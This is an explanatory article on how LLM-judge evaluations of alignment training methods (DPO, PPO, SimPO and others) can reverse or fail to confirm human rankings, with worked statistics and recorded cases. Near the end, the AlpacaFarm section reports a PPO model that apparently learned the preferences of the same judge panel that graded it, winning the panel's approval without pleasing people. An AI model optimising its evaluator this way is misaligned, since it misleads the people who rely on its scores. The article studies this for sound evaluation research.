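# When human evaluations reverse LLM-judge rankings of alignment methods

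## How training methods are compared by judges and by people

An alignment method is a way of training a language model towards behaviour that people prefer. Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that it produces better answers than existing ones. Open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post or explaining unemployment to a five-year-old, have no answer key, so someone has to read the answers and decide which is better. In early work, people did this. Now researchers usually prompt another language model, called an LLM judge, to pick the better of two responses or score a single response. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and they often agree with people, but sometimes people comparing the same two methods pick a different winner than the judge does.

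### What the methods do

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name George W. Bush, then continues with off-topic text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of both terms, and stops. The methods below are different ways of training a model to respond like this.

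- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most other methods start from an SFT model.
- PPO with a reward model begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm) then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT this way.
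- DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, is a simpler relative of DPO that does without the SFT model as a reference point during training.
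- Best-of-N sampling leaves the model alone. It draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.
- GRPO is a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each question and measures each answer against the group's scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this removes the need for PPO's "critic", an extra network typically as large as the model in training.

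The difference between DPO and SimPO is small enough to write down. Both take a prompt $x$ with a preferred and a rejected answer, and both widen the gap between the implicit rewards of the two. For an answer $y$, DPO's reward is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the SFT model, and $\beta$ a constant. SimPO's reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with $|y|$ the number of tokens, and the preferred answer also has to win by a set margin. When Meng and colleagues took out the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text. Length matters for the judging too, since LLM judges tend to favour longer answers.

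### One comparison, step by step

In their own test, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a base model with eight billion parameters, on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues. They then trained one copy of the resulting SFT model with DPO and another with SimPO, using the same preference pairs for both and tuning the settings of each method. Because the two copies shared a starting model and training data, a difference in their answers should come from the method.

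Next, both models answer the same prompts, and the judge gets the answers in pairs without the models' names. The order of the two answers turns out to matter a lot. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and then asked judges to choose. After a swap of the order, GPT-4 repeated its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Their remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Anything else is a tie. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, follow the same rule with newer judges, which were consistent across the two orders in 79% to 89% of comparisons. (Their pairs came from different models, so the test was easier.)

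A method's win rate is the share of prompts on which it wins, counting a tie as half a win. If SimPO beat DPO on 90 of 200 prompts, lost on 70 and tied on 40, its win rate would be (90 + 20)/200, or 55%.

Public benchmarks, though, usually compare each method with a fixed third model rather than with the other method, and readers then compare the two win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model in this test had a win rate of 6.2% against GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, the DPO model 18.2% and the SimPO model 22.0%. The claim that SimPO beats DPO here therefore rests on a gap of 3.8 points, plus a larger one (23.4% against 15.9%) on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

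### The judge benchmarks

Three benchmarks turn up in paper after paper. In their usual versions the judge is GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Opponent | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Scores each answer from 1 to 10 | None | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Chooses between two answers | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts | Rates its preference on a 5-point scale, in both orders | GPT-4-0314 | $20 |

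Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench by hand, with ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing and maths. It is small, and methods of similar quality tend to get the same score. With GPT-4 as judge, for example, Meng and colleagues' DPO and SimPO models both scored 7.7.

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing training methods cheaply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later added a correction for answer length. It found that the same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. The correction uses a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected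 win rate, which varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% for the same model.

To build Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to select the demanding prompts from 200,000 written by real users (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*).

Researchers still use these benchmarks in late 2026, though not always with the original judge. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a new method with SimPO on all three, partly with an open-weight Llama model as judge. Changing the judge can greatly affect the results. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports Arena-Hard results for the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released, with GPT-4.1 as the new judge. The SFT model, which had come last at 3.3% under GPT-4 Turbo, now scored above every preference-trained model in the test. Both rankings came from LLM judges, without any human evaluation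 of the answers.

### Three kinds of human reference

Paid raters are the oldest kind of human evaluator. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. Filtering by agreement keeps out careless raters, but it also tilts the reference judgments toward the researchers' own preferences.

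Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by volunteers' votes. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Arena now reports more than 82 million votes. Meng and colleagues' SimPO-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it reached 25th place, compared with 36th for the original. This is evidence that SimPO improved the starting model, but it doesn't show whether voters would have ranked it above DPO.

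Experts judge more carefully but take longer. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of Arena battles again, using a search engine to fact-check the answers and spending three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the students still disagreed with one another on a tenth to a fifth of the pairs, so no judge can agree perfectly with all of them.

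### From votes to rankings

Votes come in pairs and a leaderboard is a single list. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $m$ a score $\xi_m$ and sets the chance that $m$ beats $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of about 0.4 gives the leader a 60% chance. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C. This assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. If voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores could not represent those preferences.

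Kendall's tau measures how well the judge's ranking of models matches the human one. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Han and Kim ranked nine systems, which makes 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.889 means two swapped pairs and 0.667 means six. Li and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 20 models with Arena's and got 0.80 for Arena-Hard, 0.78 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.64 for MT-Bench, or about 19, 21 and 34 swaps out of 190 pairs. Papers often quote Spearman's correlation instead, which measures rank agreement differently and can make the agreement look stronger. For Arena-Hard, it was 0.93 on the same data.

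Cohen's kappa applies to single comparisons. It is the agreement left over after allowing for luck, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If judge and voter each pick the left-hand answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of comparisons by luck alone, so 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2. Han and Kim's five judges had a median of 0.22 against Arena votes. (They excluded tied human votes but allowed judges to declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, which pulls the figure down.)

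A judge can have a low kappa but a high tau, because disagreements in both directions can cancel when the votes are added up. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.889.

### Why judges took over

Researchers used LLM judges instead of people mostly to save money and time. In the AlpacaFarm work, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 with human raters and $12 with the LLM judges. Evaluating one model on the 805 instructions with paid raters cost $242. Meng and colleagues reported results for nine preference methods and an SFT baseline in four settings, 40 models in all. At AlpacaFarm's rates, evaluating them on that one benchmark would have cost about $9,700 with people and about $400 with the judge, not counting trial runs. Experts would have been slower still. At four minutes each, 805 comparisons take 54 hours.

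The standard evidence that LLM judges choose as people do is Zheng and colleagues' 2023 agreement study. Six models, from GPT-4 down to the untuned LLaMA-13B, answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeler about as often as two human labelers agreed with each other. The rates were 85% and 81% with ties left out, and 66% and 63% with ties included. Similarly, the AlpacaFarm judges matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human.

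The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and the labelers covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. It leaves out those where the human or GPT-4 chose a tie, or where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers, which were presumably the close calls. When labelers saw GPT-4's reasoning on comparisons where they had disagreed with it, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

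The 85% is an average over pairs of models, some much more closely matched than others. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement was about 70% when the two models had similar win rates and rose to nearly 100% when one was far ahead. Large differences, such as that between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, are easy to judge. Two training methods applied to the same base model often produce similar results, so a figure nearer 70% is more relevant when comparing them.

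If an LLM judge agrees with people 70% of the time, the two differ on 30 of every 100 untied comparisons. If the judge favors each method in half of those 30, the win rates are the same as with people. But if it favors method A in 18 and method B in 12, and people prefer A in 48 of the 100 comparisons, the judge prefers A in 54, which reverses the ranking.

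## What counts as a reversal

Whether humans and an LLM judge really disagree about the winner depends on how precise their win rates are. With only 100 comparisons, a human win rate of 48% and a judge win rate of 54% could each easily have fallen on the other side of 50% by chance.

Han and Kim define the direction of a win rate as the side of 50% it falls on, and count it as significant if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For $n$ untied comparisons between well-matched methods, the standard error is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so to be significant a win rate has to be about 10 points from 50% with 100 comparisons, 5 points with 400, and 3.5 points with AlpacaEval's 805.

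### Four outcomes

Suppose an LLM judge gives method A a 62% win rate over method B on 805 prompts, and people then compare the two methods 400 times. Four possible outcomes are worth distinguishing.

| Outcome | Definition | Example: judge 62% (±3.4), humans |
|---|---|---|
| Point reversal | Judge and humans favour different methods, whatever the uncertainty | 48% (±4.9) |
| Supported reversal | A point reversal in which both results are distinguishable from a draw | 42% (±4.8) |
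| Failure to confirm | The judge finds a winner, but the humans' result is indistinguishable from a draw | 52% (±4.9) |
| Shrinkage | Both find the same winner, but the humans' margin is smaller | 56% (±4.9) |

The labels overlap a little: the 48% result is also a failure to confirm.

A point reversal is weak evidence by itself. If two methods are equally good, the judge and the humans will favour different ones half the time. A supported reversal would happen by chance in only about one in 800 comparisons if the methods were equally good and the errors independent.

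A failure to confirm can mean that people have no preference, or that there were too few judgments to detect one. A 50% result from 5,000 judgments (±1.4 points) is good evidence of a near-draw, but the same result from 50 judgments (±14 points) is weak evidence. A failure to confirm also doesn't necessarily mean that the judge and humans disagree. They do disagree in the table, where the gap between the judge's 62% and the humans' 52% is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6. If the judge had reported 56%, the 4-point gap could have been due to chance.

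The opposite also happens, when people find a winner and the judge doesn't. Han and Kim had 23 pairs of models with a significant winner in the human votes. GPT-6 Luna, the judge that agreed least with voters, found the same winner in seven of those pairs and no significant winner in nine. In the remaining seven, it found the other model to be the winner, so those pairs are supported reversals.

### How errors on single answers change the winner

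Now leave luck aside and imagine an unlimited number of comparisons without ties. Let $h$ be the share in which people prefer A. Let $s$ be the chance that the judge picks A when people do, and $t$ the chance that it picks B when people do. The judge's win rate for A is then

$$j = hs + (1-h)(1-t).$$

The first term covers comparisons in which the judge and people both pick A, and the second covers those in which people pick B but the judge picks A. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula in different notation.

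If $s$ and $t$ are equal, the formula simplifies to

$$j - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2s-1)\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A judge with $s = t = 0.75$ halves every lead, so a human win rate of 60% becomes 55%. As long as $s$ is above one half, the multiplier is positive, so the judge's errors move $j$ towards 50% but never past it, and the judge picks the same winner as people.

A judge with equal error rates understates margins, so a human evaluation should find a larger margin than the judge did. If people prefer the same method by a smaller margin, and the difference is more than chance, $s$ and $t$ were probably unequal and the judge was biased towards the winner.

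The winner can change when the rates are unequal. For example, if $s = 0.80$ and $t = 0.70$ and people prefer A in 450 of 1,000 comparisons, the judge picks A in 360 of those and B in the other 90. Of the 550 in which people prefer B, it picks B in 385 and A in 165. A therefore wins 525 of the judge's comparisons, or 52.5%, although people prefer B by 55% to 45%. The judge agrees with people on 745 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 74.5%.

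Setting $j$ to one half gives the human win rate at which the judge changes sides:

$$h^* = \frac{t - \tfrac{1}{2}}{s + t - 1}.$$

Here it is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. For every $h$ between 0.40 and 0.50, people prefer B and the judge prefers A. Below 0.40, B's lead is large enough to survive the judge's tilt. (The formula assumes that $s + t$ is above 1, which just means that the judge does better than chance.)

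Unequal rates occur in practice. Gao and colleagues compared two older judges with human preferences on stories and summaries. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-3.5 had rates of 0.70 and 0.65, and Gemini 1.0 Pro had 0.78 and 0.53, even though the researchers had swapped the order of the answers. If Gemini's rates held for a single pair of methods, the judge would favour A whenever people preferred it in more than about 8% of comparisons. That threshold is almost certainly too pessimistic for closely matched methods, because the rates are averages over many pairs of systems. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the rates to pairs in which one system was much better. In those pairs, the judge identified the better system's wins more reliably than its losses.

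### What an agreement rate leaves open

Knowing that a judge gave A 52.5% and agrees with people about 75% of the time is not enough to tell which method people prefer. In the example above, the agreement rate is 74.5% and people prefer B. A judge with $s = t = 0.75$ would also give A 52.5%, with an agreement rate of 75%, in a contest where people prefer A by 55 to 45.

Cohen's kappa doesn't separate the two cases either (0.49 and 0.50). It is still better than raw agreement for measuring how well a judge discriminates. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench. But neither measure shows which method gains from the disagreements.

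The judge's verdicts alone can't settle this. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparisons by a judge contain no information about how much of a method's lead comes from quality and how much from bias, unless one adds assumptions or some trusted labels. More prompts don't help. On 805 prompts, 52.5% is indistinguishable from a draw. On 10,000 it has a margin of error of one point, and A's lead looks solid. All the extra data has done is turn a doubtful wrong answer into a confident one. (With human labels one can estimate $s$ and $t$ and correct $j$, which is the subject of a later section.)

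Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the reference at rate $r$, its win rate can differ from the reference win rate by at most $1 - r$ in either direction. The error reaches this maximum when all the disagreements favour the same side. At 85% agreement, a method that wins with human raters is certain to win with the judge only if people prefer it in more than 65% of comparisons.

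The limit is looser still for benchmarks with a fixed opponent, such as AlpacaEval. The judge can overrate one method and underrate the other, so only a gap of more than $2(1 - r)$ guarantees their order, or 30 points at 85% agreement. SimPO and DPO were 3.8 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. To guarantee the order of two methods that close, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 98% of items for each method. These are worst cases, since real disagreements usually go in both directions and partly cancel out.

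Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a fairly accurate judge gets the ranking exactly backwards. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as mistakes, so X scores 95 and Y, the better model, scores 90. In a milder case with real models, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the order of the ten best models still changed considerably.

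Close contests are most at risk of reversal. The range of reversed win rates always begins at 50%, so a small difference between $s$ and $t$ is enough to reverse a contest at 49%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with maths questions. Two models' accuracies differed by 0.3 points when marked against the answer key. When Mistral Large judged the same models, the difference was 4.6 points in the other direction.

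Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge's errors on close pairs do less harm to its ranking. They simulated judges that all agreed with humans on 60% of pairs but erred on different ones. The judges that erred mostly on pairs of very different quality recovered the human ranking much less well than those that erred on close pairs. Real judges showed a similar pattern on school texts that teachers had compared for difficulty. When the two texts in a pair were swapped, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

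This seems right for a long ranking, where swapping two neighbours among 20 models lowers Kendall's tau by only about 0.01. But a paper that proposes a training method usually makes a claim about just two neighbours, so swapping them reverses the whole result. The argument also depends on a judge's inconsistency on close pairs being noise that averages out over many comparisons, which is true only if $s$ and $t$ are about equal.

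### Ties

In some studies, people see no winner in a third or even half of the comparisons, while the LLM judge almost always picks one. The discussion so far has assumed that every comparison has a winner.

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PRO, which learns from ranked lists of answers. GPT-4 and three human annotators then compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. This did not compare PRO with another training method, but the results illustrate several of the outcomes above.

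| Subset | GPT-4: win / tie / loss (%) | Humans: win / tie / loss (%) | PRO's win rate: GPT-4, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60 / 5 / 35 | 20 / 55 / 25 | 62.5%, 47.5% |
| Helpful (base) | 77.5 / 0 / 22.5 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 77.5%, 50% |
| Helpful (online) | 27.5 / 12.5 / 60 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 33.8%, 45% |
| Helpful (rejection) | 55 / 0 / 45 | 30 / 60 / 10 | 55%, 60% |
| All | 55 / 4.4 / 40.6 | 22.5 / 56.3 / 21.3 | 57.2%, 50.6% |

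Song and colleagues concluded that both GPT-4 and people favoured PRO, but the human evidence for this is very weak. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 20 prompts per subset, which would make the human total 18 wins, 45 ties and 17 losses. The harmless subset is a point reversal, but with 20 prompts it would be only four wins against five losses. The first helpful subset is a failure to confirm, since GPT-4's judgments produced a clear winner and people were evenly split.

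A larger example comes from Search Arena, a version of Arena for models that can search the web. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 of its battles. Voters had called 20.5% of them ties and another 11.4% "both bad", while GPT-4.1 called 4.25% ties. Part of the difference probably comes from the judge's instructions to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information, a rule voters didn't have.

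The number of contradictions also depends on how readily a judge declares ties. GPT-4.1 picked the opposite winner to the voter in 1,102 battles. A second automatic method, which counts the relevant facts in each answer and declares a tie when the scores are close, did so in 817, mainly because it declared more ties. In battles where both the voter and the automatic judge picked a winner, the fact-counting method agreed with the voter 70% of the time and GPT-4.1 68% of the time.

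Ties can produce a reversal even when the judge agrees with every human preference. Suppose people prefer A in 20 of 100 comparisons, prefer B in 24, and call the other 56 ties. The judge matches all 44 human preferences, but it has to choose a winner in the 56 ties, and it picks A 31 times and B 25 times. A now wins by 51 to 49, which is a point reversal by the definition above. The formula with $s$ and $t$ can't describe this case, because both equal 1. It needs another number for the judge's preference on ties.

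In a direct comparison, counting ties as half a win rather than dropping them can change the margin but not the winner, because A leads under either rule if it has more wins than losses. For example, if human evaluators give A 28 wins, 60 ties and 12 losses, its win rate is 58% with ties counted as half a win and 70% with ties dropped. If an LLM judge prefers A in 70 of 100 comparisons, A's lead is smaller with human evaluators under the first rule and the same under the second. A claim that the lead shrank therefore needs a stated rule for ties.

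On benchmarks with a third model as opponent, the rule can change the order too. A method with 44 wins and 56 losses has a win rate of 44% either way. One with 20 wins, 50 ties and 30 losses has 45% if ties count as half a win, and 40% if they drop out. (Ties also affect how many human judgments a study needs, which a later section works out.)

### Cycles

A reversal between two methods requires only a winner from the human evaluation and one from the LLM judge, but rankings can be reversed only if both evaluations produce a ranking, which sometimes they don't.

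*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare several models trained from the same LLaMA-7B base. GPT-4's preferences among three of them formed a cycle. Alpaca, fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, beat FeedME, fine-tuned on answers that people had preferred, in 58% of comparisons. SuperHF, trained on whichever of its own answers a reward model scored highest, beat Alpaca in 64%. FeedME beat SuperHF in 71%.

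The same judge prefers SuperHF to Alpaca when it compares them directly, but ranks Alpaca higher when FeedME is the fixed opponent, with Alpaca scoring 58% and SuperHF 29%. A study that compared a direct human evaluation with a fixed-opponent judge benchmark could therefore find a "reversal" that came entirely from the choice of opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings from fixed-opponent benchmarks were highly sensitive to that choice. It proposes comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which makes the ranking more stable but still can't represent a cycle.

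The SuperHF cycle may be partly due to chance. GPT-4 made 640 comparisons across 28 pairs of models, or about 23 per pair, and changing two or three verdicts between Alpaca and FeedME would remove the cycle. If a coin toss decided each of the three pairs, a cycle would appear a quarter of the time. Brocai and Becker found essentially no true cycles when their judges compared individual texts. They found a milder inconsistency in 4% to 29% of groups of three, where the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. This is compatible with a ranking, since two small differences can add up to a visible one.

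People can also produce cycles between methods, even when their preferences on each kind of prompt are consistent. Suppose they prefer A to B and B to C on the third of prompts about code, B to C and C to A on the third about writing, and C to A and A to B on the third asking for advice. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. Any judge that ranks the three methods in a single order will contradict people on at least one of the three pairs.

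## Recorded reversals between training methods

The best-documented cases in which people and an LLM judge disagree about training methods come from three papers published in 2023. The judges were early versions of GPT-4, in one case mixed with older models. Researchers have since moved on to newer judges, so the results are weak evidence of how often a judge from 2026 would go wrong. But the three papers published enough detail to work out what kind of disagreement each case was.

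### DPO against PPO on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO partly on summaries of Reddit posts. They took GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already trained on human-written summaries, and trained it further with DPO and with PPO. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones. At their best settings, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%.

To check the GPT-4 judge, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical fields, each compared 25 pairs of summaries, though one finished too late to be counted. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, the setting where PPO did best. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. The other summary came from DPO, the SFT model, or PPO at temperature 1, which was included as a deliberately weak entry. GPT-4 judged the same match-ups with two different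 prompts.

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Win rate: GPT-4, simple prompt | Win rate: GPT-4, concise prompt | Win rate: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 272 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT | 122 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 199 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that a good summary is precise, concise, and free of unimportant details. The volunteers saw only the simple question, so GPT-4 needed an extra instruction to come close to the answer that people gave without it.

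With the simple prompt, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO to DPO, choosing DPO in 47% of about 150 pairs, while the volunteers chose DPO in 58% of 272 judgments. This is a point reversal but not a supported one, because GPT-4's result has a margin of error of 8 points and is therefore close to a draw. The volunteers' margin is about 6 points if all their judgments are independent. They aren't quite independent, because most pairs were judged by two volunteers, so a later section widens this margin.

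But GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed by more than chance. They picked different summaries in 30% of the judgments. For their win rates to end up 11 points apart, the volunteer must have chosen DPO while GPT-4 chose PPO in about 20.5% of judgments (roughly 56), and the reverse in about 9.5% (roughly 26). A split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance even with half as many judgments. With the concise prompt, the same calculation gives 18.5% against 14.5%, which is nearly even.

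These figures also give the error rates $s$ and $t$ from the previous section, with DPO as method A. The rates were $s \approx 0.65$ and $t \approx 0.77$ for the simple prompt, and $s \approx 0.68$ and $t \approx 0.65$ for the concise prompt. At the simple prompt's rates, GPT-4 would have favoured DPO only if the volunteers had preferred it in more than about 65% of the pairs.

With the simple prompt, the LLM judge's choices matched the volunteers' slightly more often on this match-up (70% against 67%), even though its overall winner was wrong. A researcher who chose between the prompts by agreement rate would therefore have kept the simple one.

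The SFT row has attracted less attention, but the disagreement there is just as large. GPT-4 preferred PPO to the SFT model by about 70 to 30 with either prompt. The volunteers preferred PPO by 57 to 43, and with 122 judgments the margin of error is 9 points, so their result does not confirm PPO's lead. The small sample is probably not the only explanation, because the concise prompt and the volunteers disagreed on 21% of these pairs, and the volunteer preferred the SFT model in about three quarters of those cases. The concise prompt removed most of the discrepancy between GPT-4 and the volunteers in the DPO comparison, but much less of it here.

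In all three match-ups and with both prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO at temperature 0 more favorably than the volunteers did. Rafailov and colleagues tried the second prompt because they had noticed that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. If GPT-4 also favored PPO in the main experiment, DPO's 61% to 57% lead may understate its advantage.

They used the concise prompt for that main experiment because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. This was sensible and they reported it openly, but it means the human data helped to pick the judge and so can't also serve as an independent test of it. The effect is probably small, because there were only two prompts to choose from.

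Other results in the paper rely on GPT-4 judgments that no volunteer checked. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, using the concise prompt with "forum post" changed to "news article". For dialogue, a third prompt asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful. One published dialogue example asks for 7 plus 2. The dataset's preferred answer was 11, while the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose 11, calling it direct and accurate, and the paper points out the mistake.

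### AlpacaFarm's two mismatches, and a third

Dubois and colleagues compared paid human raters with a panel of 13 LLM judges, five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Both the raters and the panel judged each system's answers to 805 instructions against Davinci003's.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Ten systems have both a panel and a human win rate, and the two rankings disagree on the order of two of the 45 pairs. But several of the ten, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA-7B, are so far apart that almost any judge would order them correctly. Among only the systems that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, the value given by one swapped pair among six systems.

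The first reversal is between SFT 10k and SFT 52k, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 and 52,000 examples. Humans rated SFT 10k higher (44.3% to 40.7%), while the panel rated SFT 52k higher (39.2% to 36.7%).

On 805 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap between two win rates has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The human gap of 3.6 points is inside it, and so is the panel's gap of 2.5 points in the other direction. This is a point reversal in which neither side found a clear winner. (The margin treats the two win rates as independent. Both systems answered the same prompts, so the true margin is somewhat smaller. For 3.6 points to be significant, the correlation between their results on single prompts would have to exceed about 0.44, which seems high given how often the raters disagreed with one another.)

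In the second mismatch, humans put PPO ahead of ChatGPT by 55.1% to 52.9%, while the panel put ChatGPT ahead by 61.4% to 46.8%. The panel's 14.6-point gap is far outside the noise, but the human gap of 2.2 points is well within it. By these numbers, the human point estimates reverse the panel's ranking, and the human evaluation fails to confirm it.

Dubois and colleagues didn't regard either mismatch as a major mistake, because they didn't expect SFT 52k to be much worse than SFT 10k, or a seven-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by a lot. They attributed ChatGPT's poor results with the raters to its instructions to keep answers under 1,000 characters, since both the raters and the panel preferred longer answers. In a later test with a slightly different LLM judge and no length limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%.

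A bigger problem with the second mismatch is that the two PPO figures belong to different models. The panel judged a PPO model trained on the panel's own preferences, while the raters judged one trained on human preferences. This design suits AlpacaFarm's purpose of testing whether a cheap all-simulated experiment predicts the result of an expensive all-human one, but the mismatch doesn't show that people and the panel disagree about the same answers.

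In a separate experiment, the raters also evaluated a panel-trained PPO model and gave it 43%, about 10 points below ChatGPT. People and the panel agree that ChatGPT is better than this model, so there is no reversal in this case.

But the 43% reveals another disagreement, which Dubois and colleagues don't list as a mismatch. The panel preferred panel-trained PPO to the SFT 10k model it started from, by 46.8% to 36.7%. The raters gave the two models 43% and 44%. According to the panel, PPO had improved the model by 10 points, and according to people it hadn't improved it at all. (This assumes that both PPO figures refer to the same saved version of the model. The paper describes the one that people rated as the best of its kind, so they probably do.)

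This is a strong failure to confirm, because the panel's gap and the human gap differ by about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Unlike the ChatGPT case, it also compares two training methods like for like, on one base model.

A likely reason is that the same panel of 13 judges was used for both training and evaluation. Its preferences, with a quarter flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency, trained the reward model that PPO then optimised. The panel graded the result without the flipping, so PPO may have learned what this panel preferred. The raters did not disfavour PPO in general, since they gave it 55% when the reward model was trained on human preferences and 50% when it was trained on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt.

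The panel's scores therefore predicted the gain from PPO as a method, but not how people would rate the panel-trained model. They put PPO about 10 points ahead of SFT, and PPO trained on human preferences beat SFT by about 11 points with human raters. But people liked the panel-trained model no better than the SFT model, so its 46.8% would have been a poor reason to release it.

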